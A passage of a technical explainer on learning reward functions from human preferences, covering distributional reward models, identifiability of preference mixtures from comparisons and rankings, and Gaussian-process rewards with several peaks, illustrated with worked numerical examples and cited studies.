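where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction falls to 64%. Training can therefore account for inconsistent answers about an option by widening its distribution, without moving its mean.

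The categorical version chooses n evenly spaced reward levels u₁ to uₙ (ten of them in the chatbot experiments) and learns a probability for each level. Its loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p(u_i\mid a)\,p(u_j\mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where w is 1 if uᵢ is above uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent several peaks, which a normal distribution can't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on invented data in which the options run from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's reward equals its position. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss either doubles the reward or reduces it to zero. Average reward rises steadily across the range, but the Borda count drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold because the upper options lose to nearly everything half the time. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional models gave each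 option above 0.8 a wide spread of possible rewards.

To summarise a whole dataset, they borrow a measure from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the options' mean rewards, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within options. An r² of 1 means the options explain all the variation in reward. A lower value means hidden context explains more of it.

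They trained models on the HH-RLHF chatbot comparisons, using labels for helpfulness alone, labels for harmlessness alone, and both together.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was clearly lower for the combined data, as it should be if it detects a mixture of criteria. The values can only be interpreted by comparison, since 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from a single criterion in the other. They also depend on the choice of options. If the average variance within options is 1 and the variance of their means is 1, r² is 0.5. Adding some options that everyone finds terrible could raise the variance of the means to 9 and r² to 0.9, even if people disagreed just as much about the rest. Ordinary noise also lowers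 r², so a low value doesn't prove that there are separate groups, but it is a reason to repeat questions and compare annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also had to make the mixture harder to see before testing the method. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, and most in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original label, it agreed with that label 63% of the time, which they describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and human annotators. The experiment is good evidence that r² falls when researchers deliberately hide a criterion, but it is less informative about how often criteria are hidden in real datasets.

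The distributions also offer a cautious way to rank answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by a low quantile of its distribution, which is close to the worst reward it gets in any context. Compared with scoring by the mean, this made the model less likely to rank harmful answers above harmless ones on prompts designed to elicit harm, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. However, the same method could favor answers that omit the Pell Grant, because with the rewards used earlier, mentioning it has a worst case of −1 and omitting it has a worst case of 0.

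### What separate distributions miss

Distributional preference learning treats the rewards of the two options as independent draws. Real contexts often move both rewards together. Suppose one of two equally large groups gives option a a reward of 1.1 and option b a reward of 1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0. Everyone prefers a, so it wins every comparison. But anyone who knew only the two separate distributions would have to consider four equally likely combinations:

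| Reward drawn for a | Reward drawn for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | a |
| 1.1 | 0 | a |
| 0.1 | 1 | b |
| 0.1 | 0 | a |

They would predict that a wins 75% of the time. Training on the real comparisons would push the model away from the true distributions, because it could predict a 100% win rate for a by giving the two options narrow distributions that don't overlap. The model would then rank a and b correctly but show no sign that the two groups score both options very differently. A narrow fitted distribution is therefore weak evidence that people agree about an option's reward.

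When several people judge the same pair, the spread in their preferences can be checked directly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on such data and found that models that output a single number predict similar rewards whether annotators agree or are divided. Models that output a distribution were much more useful for identifying divisive answers. A mean-and-variance model trained assuming independence did worse than the paper's own version at both predicting preferences and identifying divisive answers.

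### Quantiles, samples and anchors

Dorka starts from ratings instead of comparisons. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of the ratings by penalising errors unequally. For a rating y and a prediction q, the loss at level τ is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & y<q\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, the loss penalises predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. If half the ratings of an answer are 0 and half are 10, ordinary regression predicts 5. Quantile regression predicts 0 at every level below 0.5 and 10 at every level above it, and this jump shows that the ratings form two groups.

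The full model estimates 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network uses the prompt to give each attribute a weight, and the model takes the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at each level. This averaging can erase conflicts between attributes, although Dorka presents the result as a mixture that can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks. If an answer always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal, every averaged quantile is 0.5, whereas a true mixture would have one peak at 0 and another at 1.

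Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A similar model that predicts a single number per attribute scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that his model handles conflicting annotations better, but the difference is small and the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. He leaves training on raw, conflicting labels to future work.

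*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests its predicted reward distributions against actual disagreement between people. The model generates samples of the reward for an answer, which can form several clusters. In one test dataset, several people rated the same answer from 0 to 4, and their ratings often fell into separate groups instead of scattering around a mean. The model's samples formed separate clusters more often for answers on which people disagreed strongly. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, but a tendency across many answers doesn't mean that the clusters are right for any particular one.

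In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons can't determine the scale of the mean-and-variance model. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no prediction, so a standard deviation of 2 is meaningless by itself. r² stays the same under this multiplication because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

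Their remedy is to ask two extra yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores (values of Φ⁻¹) for the shares of people who say yes, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above the first threshold and 50% put it above the second, the scores are about 1 and 0, so both the mean and the standard deviation are about 1. If the shares for another answer are 98% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 0.5.

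Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with divided annotators. However, they labelled each answer by comparing a single score with the two thresholds, instead of asking a panel of people the two questions. The score came from another reward model or from judges' ratings. Each answer therefore has only one yes or no per question, which doesn't directly measure how people would have divided over it.

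## Collecting answers that can separate different reward functions

Suppose two equally large groups have opposite rewards for three options. The first group gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second gives them −2, 0 and 2. If two options differ by d for the first group, they differ by −d for the second. The chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first of the two is therefore

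$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=\frac12$$

Every pair splits 50:50, as it would if nobody had a preference. Without a record of who gave which answer, a million more comparisons would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

Rankings of all three options give a different result. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the first group produces the order A, B, C with probability 0.87 × 0.88 ≈ 0.76 and the second group with probability 0.002, so the average across the two groups is 0.38.

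| Ranking, best to worst | Mirrored groups | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| C, B, A | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Each of the other four | 0.06 | 0.17 |

People don't have to give the full order. If each person only picks a favourite from the three, B wins 12% of the time instead of 33%, because both groups have something they like better. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses an identity that turns such picks into rankings. The share of people who would rank A over B over C equals the share who prefer B to C, minus the share who pick B as the best of the three. Here that is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38.

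### How much pairs can show

The mirrored groups are an unusual case. A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of shares and reward functions, apart from how the groups are numbered. It is generically identifiable if this fails only for combinations of values that a random draw would have zero probability of hitting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons alone if there are at least five options. This weakens the argument of Myers and colleagues, who gave the existence of failures as a reason to abandon pairwise comparisons.

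It doesn't help much in practice near the exceptions, because it assumes unlimited data. If the mirrored groups make up 51% and 49% of people, A beats B 50.8% of the time. A team would need about 17,000 answers on that pair to distinguish this from 50%, and would then probably conclude that everyone leans slightly towards A. If the shares are 60% and 40%, A beats B 57.6% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two results predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, but it actually does so 60% of the time. The mixture causes this gap, but detecting it takes roughly 1,000 answers on each pair, and a sceptic could still blame the noise formula instead of hidden groups.

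Pairwise comparisons work less well when tastes vary smoothly. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study populations in which each person's rewards are drawn from a correlated normal distribution, so someone who likes A unusually well may also tend to like B. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many such distributions give the same result on every pair. This is plausible because three options yield only three pairwise percentages, while the distribution has four unknowns even after fixing the zero point and the scale, two for the average rewards and two for how the rewards vary together. The gap grows as options are added. Best-of-three choices, however, determine the whole distribution.

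A different training method can't supply the missing information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, also fails to maximise average reward when users' preferences differ. Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and argue for three-way or otherwise richer answers, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

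### Detecting a mixture and recovering it

Rankings of three options can show that the mirrored groups aren't indifferent. Working out what the groups want is harder, because quite different mixtures can produce the same rankings. Suppose everyone likes B and C equally and people differ only in how much they like A.

| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% of people, who put A first 20% of the time | 80% of people, who put A first 60% of the time |
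| Population 2 | 30% of people, who put A first 80% of the time | 70% of people, who put A first 40% of the time |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and last in 19%, and B and C split the remaining places evenly. Each of the six possible orders is as common in one population as in the other. But a fifth of people in the first population like A least, while everyone in the second likes A most. A team therefore can't learn from three-way rankings whether that dissatisfied minority exists, however many rankings it collects.

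This example follows a construction by Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. They prove that M groups are not always identifiable from full rankings of 2M − 1 or fewer options. Two groups therefore need at least four options, and Zhao and colleagues prove that four are always enough.

The problem may already have affected a published analysis. Gormley and Murphy fitted four groups to voters' rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that four groups can't always be recovered from rankings of five options, so a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well, although they don't show that one does.

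For larger numbers of groups, they prove that M Plackett–Luce groups are generically identifiable from full rankings of K options if K is at least 6 and

$$M\le\left\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

| Options ranked (K) | Groups allowed by the formula | Number of groups from which exceptions are known to exist |
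|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 24 | 6 |

With eight options, for instance, a team can recover almost any mixture of six groups, but not some special mixtures of five or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since at K = 4 the formula gives only one group, while the separate proof for four options covers two.

### Several answers from one person

The proof of this formula works by splitting one long ranking into three shorter ones. With six options, these are the order of A and B, the order of C and D, and the order of E and F. Once a person's group is fixed, the Plackett–Luce model makes the three orders independent of one another, so any link between them across the whole population must come from the groups. If the three parts have n₁, n₂ and n₃ possible outcomes, M groups are generically identifiable when

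$$\min(M,n_1)+\min(M,n_2)+\min(M,n_3)\ \ge\ 2M+2$$

For two groups and three pairs, both sides equal 6. The argument doesn't depend on the rest of the ranking, so a team could instead ask each person for three ordinary comparisons on separate pairs and keep each person's answers together.

Two linked answers aren't enough to separate two groups. Two comparisons have four possible combinations of answers, which give three independent percentages, but there are five unknowns: one group's share, which fixes the other's, and each group's chance of picking the first option in each pair. Three comparisons have eight combinations, which give seven independent percentages for seven unknowns. In their review of earlier methods, Zhang and colleagues likewise note that one common technique needs at least three comparisons known to come from the same type of person. Some studies need many more; Wu and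 colleagues, for example, assume that every person compares every pair.

Mirrored groups are easy to detect when each person's three answers are linked. Suppose the two groups have opposite favourites in every pair, and each person picks their group's favourite 88% of the time. All three of a person's answers will then match one group's favourites about 69% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone is indifferent. The method fails if the groups agree about one of the three pairs, because the answer to that pair then gives no information about group membership. Comparing A with B and C with D also doesn't show how much better A is than C. A team can connect all the options by giving different people different but overlapping sets of pairs.

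Three answers per person may be enough to describe the groups but too few to tell which group a person belongs to. In the same example, assigning each person to the group that most of their three answers match is right 96% of the time. This falls to 65% if people pick their favourites only 60% of the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a formula for the earlier test of asking one person the same question twice. For each possible type of person, take the chance of answering A minus the chance of answering B, and let τ be the variance of this difference across types. Then

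$$\frac{\tau}{2}=P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves})$$

In the 88% example, two people disagree half the time and the same person changes their answer 21% of the time, so τ is 0.58. If everyone is indifferent, both rates are 50% and τ is zero. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type, so τ is too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it. The formula also treats each question separately, so it doesn't show whether the people who disagree about one pair are the same people who disagree about the next.

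An even split may also come from people who have no answer and pick at random because they must choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" or "can't say" option measures how common this is. They simulated questions that called for one of three responses: treating the disagreement as noise, personalising, or asking for more information. With 512 anonymous forced choices per question, a rule for picking the response did little better than chance. Adding either repeats or abstentions resolved part of the confusion, but only adding both reliably resolved all of it. The simulated data obeyed the proof's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test it on people.

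### Learning two reward functions from rankings

Myers and colleagues, who proposed the example of the banana and the three shelves, tried the ranking approach with robots. Each trajectory ξ has a list of known features Φ(ξ), such as the shelf and the speed, and each of M reward functions is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights ω. The share α of the answers that comes from each reward function is also unknown. For a query Q that asks for a ranking of K trajectories, the probability of a ranking x is

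$$P(x\mid Q)=\alpha_1\,PL_1(x)+\alpha_2\,PL_2(x)+\dots+\alpha_M\,PL_M(x)$$

where PLₘ(x) is the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking when the m-th reward function supplies the rewards. Each term covers the full ranking, so a single reward function has to explain all of it. This is what links the judgements within it.

Many combinations of weights and shares may fit a handful of rankings. Myers and colleagues draw 100 samples of plausible combinations from the posterior instead of searching for one best fit, for example with expectation–maximisation. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from a guess and proposes small random changes. It always accepts a change that makes the guess more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. The posterior has several peaks, partly because swapping the names of the two reward functions changes nothing. A single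 run can get stuck on one peak, so they make 100 separate runs of 200 steps and keep only the last guess from each.

The samples then determine the next query. The program looks for the set of trajectories with the highest expected information gain:

$$I=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\left[\log\frac{P(x\mid Q,\theta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}P(x\mid Q,\theta')}\right]$$

Here θ and θ′ stand for the weights and shares in a sample. The gain is high when each sample makes a confident prediction but different samples predict different answers. If two samples are equally plausible, and one predicts that an option wins 90% of the time while the other predicts 10%, the answer gives 0.53 bits of information on average. If both predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to guess but gives no information. For the same reason, comparing any two of the mirrored groups' options gives 0 bits for deciding between mirrored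 groups and indifference, while ranking all three gives about 0.14. An older method, volume removal, can choose questions that are as hard for the person to answer as for the program to predict, such as ranking several nearly identical trajectories.

Myers and colleagues generated 1,000 trajectories for LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft, and 351 for the task with the Fetch robot arm and banana. All the main experiments used two reward functions and rankings of six trajectories, the smallest number for which the factorial condition allows two groups. Myers and colleagues extend that condition to queries that each show only K trajectories from a larger collection.

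The first simulation used 100 pairs of experts answering 15 random queries. The two-function model's error fell with more answers, while the one-function model's median error stayed roughly flat. This was close to inevitable because the score measured the distance to both experts' true weights, and one set of weights can't match two different experts.

A comparison on real people's rankings gives only limited support for the two-function model, because the one-function baseline was weak. On LunarLander, the two-function model predicted held-out rankings better than the baseline, with an average log-probability of −5.91 compared with −8.23. On Fetch, the difference was not significant. The baseline added up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and rescaled the result. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, assigning equal probability to all 720 possible orders would score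 −6.58, which is better than the baseline did on LunarLander. A properly fitted Plackett–Luce model with one reward function would have been a fairer comparison.

The evidence for choosing queries by information gain is stronger. Across 75 simulated pairs of experts on LunarLander, this method recovered the weights significantly better than random queries or volume removal. It also needed about 35% less data than random queries, and 60% less than volume removal, to predict answers equally well. Landers trained on the resulting reward functions earned more of the experts' true reward. In the Fetch simulation, information gain made no significant difference to the error in the weights. Myers and colleagues suggest that the set of trajectories may have been too small, or the task too easy. Information gain still improved predictions significantly there and reduced the data needed by about 25%.

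Another simulation used five reward functions with rankings of six items, although the factorial condition allows only two functions for rankings of that length. Choosing queries by information gain still worked much better than the other methods. This suggests that the condition is too strict for rewards that depend on a few known features, though beating other methods doesn't prove that the program found all five functions. Fitting seven functions instead of five did little harm, and only the fit with one function was significantly worse.

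Two online studies then tested the method on people. In the first, 24 participants ranked LunarLander trajectories. Each query came with an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. One instruction had a 60% chance of appearing and the other 40%, and the learning program did not receive the instructions. In the second, 26 participants worked in 13 pairs and ranked video clips of the real Fetch robot according to their own preferences. For each query, one member of the pair had a 60% chance of answering and the other 40%, and the program had no information about who answered. Each participant in the first study, and each pair in the second, ranked 15 sets chosen by information gain, 15 random sets, and 10 more random sets for evaluation.

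On LunarLander, the model predicted as well from 9 or 10 queries chosen by information gain as from 15 random ones, about 35% fewer. On Fetch, information gain reduced the number of queries by about 10%. It did significantly better over the course of learning, but the two methods were nearly equal by the end. These scores measure how well the model predicts new rankings, so they don't show that the two fitted reward functions matched the two instructions or the two people. A team would need to know that before giving each group its own robot.

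### Choosing what to ask

In the LunarLander study, recording the instruction for each query would have separated the answers for the two tasks, and a reward function could then have been fitted to each in the ordinary way. Recording who answered would not have separated them, because the instruction could change from one query to the next. In the Fetch study, an anonymous code for each participant would have been enough to separate the answers.

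Recording context is the easiest choice when the software already has the information, such as which instructions a rater saw, because it adds no work for the rater. Asking about mood or income adds work and creates sensitive records. The larger limitation is that the team has to guess in advance which factor matters.

Linked comparisons need no such guess, provided the person's reward function stays the same from one answer to the next. They can also take little extra work, since a team that planned 3,000 comparisons can ask 1,000 people for three each and attach a random code to each person. This samples fewer people than asking 3,000 people once each. If moods change from day to day, each person should answer all three questions in one sitting. Repeating a question uses an answer that could have covered a new pair, so it makes sense to repeat only a small share of the questions.

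Rankings are the best choice when the unknown factor may change between questions, because a single ranking captures several judgements made in the same moment. They also take the most work, since even the most efficient sorting procedure can need ten pairwise judgements to order six options and 22 to order ten. Ranking six chatbot answers of 300 words means reading 1,800 words, while comparing two means reading 600. Myers and colleagues made ranking easier by letting people click on their favourite, then on the best of what remained, but they still warn that rankings long enough for many groups may take too much time.

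Shorter answer formats can reduce the work if there are only two groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with four or more options, two Plackett–Luce groups are identifiable if people list only their top three. The groups are also identifiable if the team combines top-two lists with pairwise comparisons, or asks people for a single favourite from sets of two, three and four options.

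## Fitting one person's reward function when it has several peaks

Some people like tea iced or hot but not lukewarm. Suppose one of them always rates a cup at 5 °C as 1, at 35 °C as −1 and at 65 °C as 1. Splitting the data by person or mood would not separate the peaks, because both belong to one stable reward function. Fitting these ratings requires a type of function that can have two peaks.

A linear reward function can't have a peak inside the range, since its highest point is always at an end. Here the best-fitting straight line is flat at 0.33, so every temperature gets the same reward. An ideal-point reward function, which falls with distance from a single favourite, has only one peak. The best-fitting single-peaked curve of any shape gives one of the two favourites its correct rating of 1 and the other two cups 0 each.

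A quadratic fits all three ratings exactly:

$$r(T)=2\left(\frac{T-35}{30}\right)^2-1$$

But this function's only turning point is the trough at 35 °C, and it keeps rising on both sides. It gives tea at 95 °C a reward of 7, so a system that maximises the function and can serve tea at any temperature up to 95 °C will serve scalding tea.

A neural network's reward function can have many peaks, but it need not have one near 65 °C. For example, a network with two ReLU hidden units can fit the ratings with |T − 35|/15 − 1. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a threshold and rises linearly on the other. This function gives 65 °C a reward of 1 but keeps rising, so 95 °C gets a reward of 3.

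A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any data arrive, the reward at each temperature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in this example, standard deviation 1. A kernel sets how strongly the rewards at two temperatures x and x′ are correlated:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades. With ℓ = 10 °C, the correlation is 0.88 for cups 5 °C apart and 0.01 for cups 30 °C apart. A rating therefore changes the predictions for similar cups but barely affects those for very different ones.

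| Function fitted to the three ratings | 35 °C | 60 °C | 65 °C | 95 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic | −1 | 0.39 | 1 | 7 |
| Small neural network | −1 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 3 °C | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 10 °C | −1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 100 °C | −1 | 0.41 | 1 | 6.0 |

With ℓ = 10 °C, the prediction at 95 °C returns almost to 0 and its standard deviation returns to 1, which is correct for a cup unlike any the person has tried. With ℓ = 100 °C, the Gaussian process behaves much like the quadratic and predicts 6.0 at 95 °C, with a standard deviation of only 0.06.

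### How a Gaussian process learns from comparisons

People usually compare options instead of rating them. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, keep the same prior over functions f and add a formula for the probability of each answer:

$$P(A\succ B\mid f)=\Phi\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here σ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement of each option, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the recorded answers.

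This posterior is awkward to calculate with. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) points out that even a single comparison makes it no longer a Gaussian process. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable rewards and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there.

Suppose σ is 0.5, ℓ is 10 °C, and the tea drinker prefers 5 °C to 35 °C. Before the drinker answers, the difference between the two rewards has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. Afterwards, its exact mean is 1.0, but the Laplace approximation gives 0.75 because the true posterior is skewed and its peak lies below its mean. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that expectation propagation is slower but more accurate.

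If the person then prefers 65 °C to 35 °C, the most probable rewards become about 0.29 at 5 °C, −0.58 at 35 °C and 0.29 at 65 °C, so two answers have produced a curve with two peaks. Chu and Ghahramani prove that finding the most probable rewards is a convex problem once ℓ and σ are fixed, so the search can't get stuck on a second-best solution even when the curve has several peaks.

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the rewards, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one reference option to 0. They then choose each new question by information gain, the rule that Myers and colleagues later applied to rankings.

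Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on comparisons made from five datasets of known numerical values, such as house prices. Their Gaussian process had a lower average error than a support vector machine, another standard method, on all five datasets, and the difference was significant on three. On a dataset of computer processors, for example, it got 12.1% of new comparisons wrong, against 15.3% for the support vector machine. Both methods used the same flexible kind of kernel, and the comparisons didn't come from people, so these results don't show how much flexibility helps in modelling people's preferences.

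### The mini-golf study

Bıyık and colleagues tested that on the mini-golf game with eight targets. Ten people each gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot and had no information about the targets' scores or positions. Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods, plus five random comparisons for testing. They then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

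| Reward function and questions | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers, so the difference between 74% and 62% is six answers, although Bıyık and colleagues report it as significant. The ratings are stronger evidence that the flexible function helped the robot. They don't show that it learned all eight peaks, since a robot that had found only one good target would also get a high rating.

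The linear method was bound to struggle with any target away from the edges. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that better features, such as the distance to each target, could let it represent the scores, but choosing those features would require knowing where the targets were.

The simulations in the 2020 experiments provide less evidence about multiple peaks because the simulated people had linear or quadratic reward functions, and a quadratic has at most one peak away from the edges.

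More flexible reward models can also need more data. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) kept the reward function linear so that one person could train a robot quickly. Participants taught an arm with seven joints a reaching task in about 30 minutes. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) included a simulated swimming robot with ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear model after 200 questions.

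A neural network is usually an even worse choice for one person's answers, because it typically needs tens of thousands of comparisons, by Bıyık and colleagues' estimate. With very large datasets, neural networks have the advantage over Gaussian processes. The time to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so ten times as many options take about 1,000 times as long. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes Gaussian processes as less suitable for training language models, both for this reason and because they handle many dimensions poorly.

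### Learning several peaks from demonstrations

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun applied the same idea to demonstrations. They kept the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues but replaced its weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process. Their program estimates the rewards at a limited number of points, uses the Gaussian process to fill in the rest, and calculates how probable the demonstrated actions would be under those rewards. It adjusts the estimates and the kernel together to make the demonstrations more probable, with a penalty for complicated functions. The kernel has a separate weight for each feature, so the program can learn to ignore features that don't matter.

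One test used a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A square was good if it was within three steps of one colour and within two steps of another, bad if it was near the first colour only, and neutral otherwise. The map therefore had a separate good patch wherever the two colours lay close together. From 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned a reward function that led to behaviour as good as the true reward function did. Linear models improved with more demonstrations but still did worse.

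Levine and colleagues also moved the objects and tested the learned reward functions on the new maps. The Gaussian process still did well, because it had learned the rule about the two colours instead of the positions of the patches. In a second test, a driver had to go as fast as possible but slow down near police vehicles. The Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the original roads when the features were discrete, but much better on new roads.

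Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear models, and expect a linear model to do about as well when someone already knows the right features. The coloured grid is the more relevant test, because the police task involves an interaction between two features more than several peaks.

Demonstrations give little information about the troughs between peaks. Someone who makes tea at 5 °C and 65 °C shows where the peaks are, but reveals little about how bad the temperatures in between are. Lee, Choi and Oh address this by adding demonstrations of what not to do. In the tea example, the person could pour away a lukewarm cup to show that its temperature is bad.

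### Choosing the length scale

Chu and Ghahramani choose the length scale by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the recorded answers averaged over all functions the prior allows. A very long length scale makes sharp changes improbable, and a very short one spreads the prior over too many wiggly functions.

For the three tea ratings, the evidence is overwhelmingly against a length scale of 100 °C, because such a smooth function would almost never go from 1 to −1 and back within 60 °C. The evidence is almost the same for length scales of 3 °C and 10 °C, because the person has tried no two cups close enough together to distinguish them. Yet these two length scales predict rewards of 0.25 and 0.85 for a cup at 60 °C, so asking about that cup would help more than asking again about 5 °C and 65 °C. The new cup shouldn't be too close in temperature to one already rated, because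 few people could tell 64 °C from 65 °C. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) includes such limits on what people can tell apart among the things a model should allow for.

A length scale that is too long produces confident mistakes on held-out comparisons, often all in the same direction, such as predicting that the person prefers lukewarm tea to iced tea. A length scale that is too short fits the recorded answers well but predicts close to 50% for any pair of new options.

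Giving each feature its own length scale can lower or raise the error. In Chu and Ghahramani's tests, it lowered the error on house prices from 12.9% to 10.4%, with 13 features and 700 training comparisons. On a chemical dataset with 27 features, it raised the error from 14.4% to 16.6%, probably because 100 training comparisons were too few to set 27 length scales.

A single length scale also works poorly for some reward functions. In golf, for example, the reward is flat over most of the ground and jumps at the edge of a target. Levine and colleagues handle such cases by stretching the part of a feature's range where the reward changes quickly. The extra settings create more ways for the fitting to go wrong, and they had to restart it from several random points to get consistently good results.

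### Peaks that the questions miss

If a golf target takes up a tenth of the range of speeds and a tenth of the range of angles, it covers 1% of possible shots. Fifteen random comparisons include 30 shots, and there is a 74% chance that all 30 miss the target.

Choosing questions by information gain should help, but only if the model is uncertain about the regions where another peak could be. Suppose the tea drinker's first answer is that 65 °C beats 35 °C. With a length scale of 100 °C, the model predicts that iced tea at 5 °C is even worse than tea at 35 °C. With a length scale of 10 °C, it gives iced tea a reward close to 0, as it would any untried cup, and ranks it above tea at 35 °C. Information gain should therefore favour a question about iced tea more strongly with the shorter length scale.

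A program that only needs to find the best option can ask fewer questions by ignoring regions that look poor, but it may then miss a peak. In their 2023 paper, Bıyık and colleagues compared their usual rule with one that always includes the option that currently looks best. With 1,000 trajectories, the second rule considers 999 pairs instead of about 500,000, and it took 0.12 seconds per question instead of about 83. In a driving simulation, it also found good trajectories sooner, but after more questions the usual rule found better ones. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the faster rule can occasionally fail to explore a region that looks poor but contains the best trajectory. With the swimming robot, the faster rule did better throughout all 200 questions.

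*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact formula for another rule, which picks the comparison expected to improve the final choice most. The rule often did better than existing ones on the paper's benchmarks, but Wu and Gardner also describe a case that shows its limits.

A missed peak is hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures, because test questions drawn in the same way as the training questions will usually miss it too. Most random trajectories in the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues were uninteresting (one robot often failed to hit the object it was supposed to throw), so they picked test trajectories that were spread well apart. The model's own uncertainty is a less reliable guide to coverage with comparisons than with ratings. It stays high even at options the person has already compared, because a comparison never measures an option's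 reward directly (*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, 2026).

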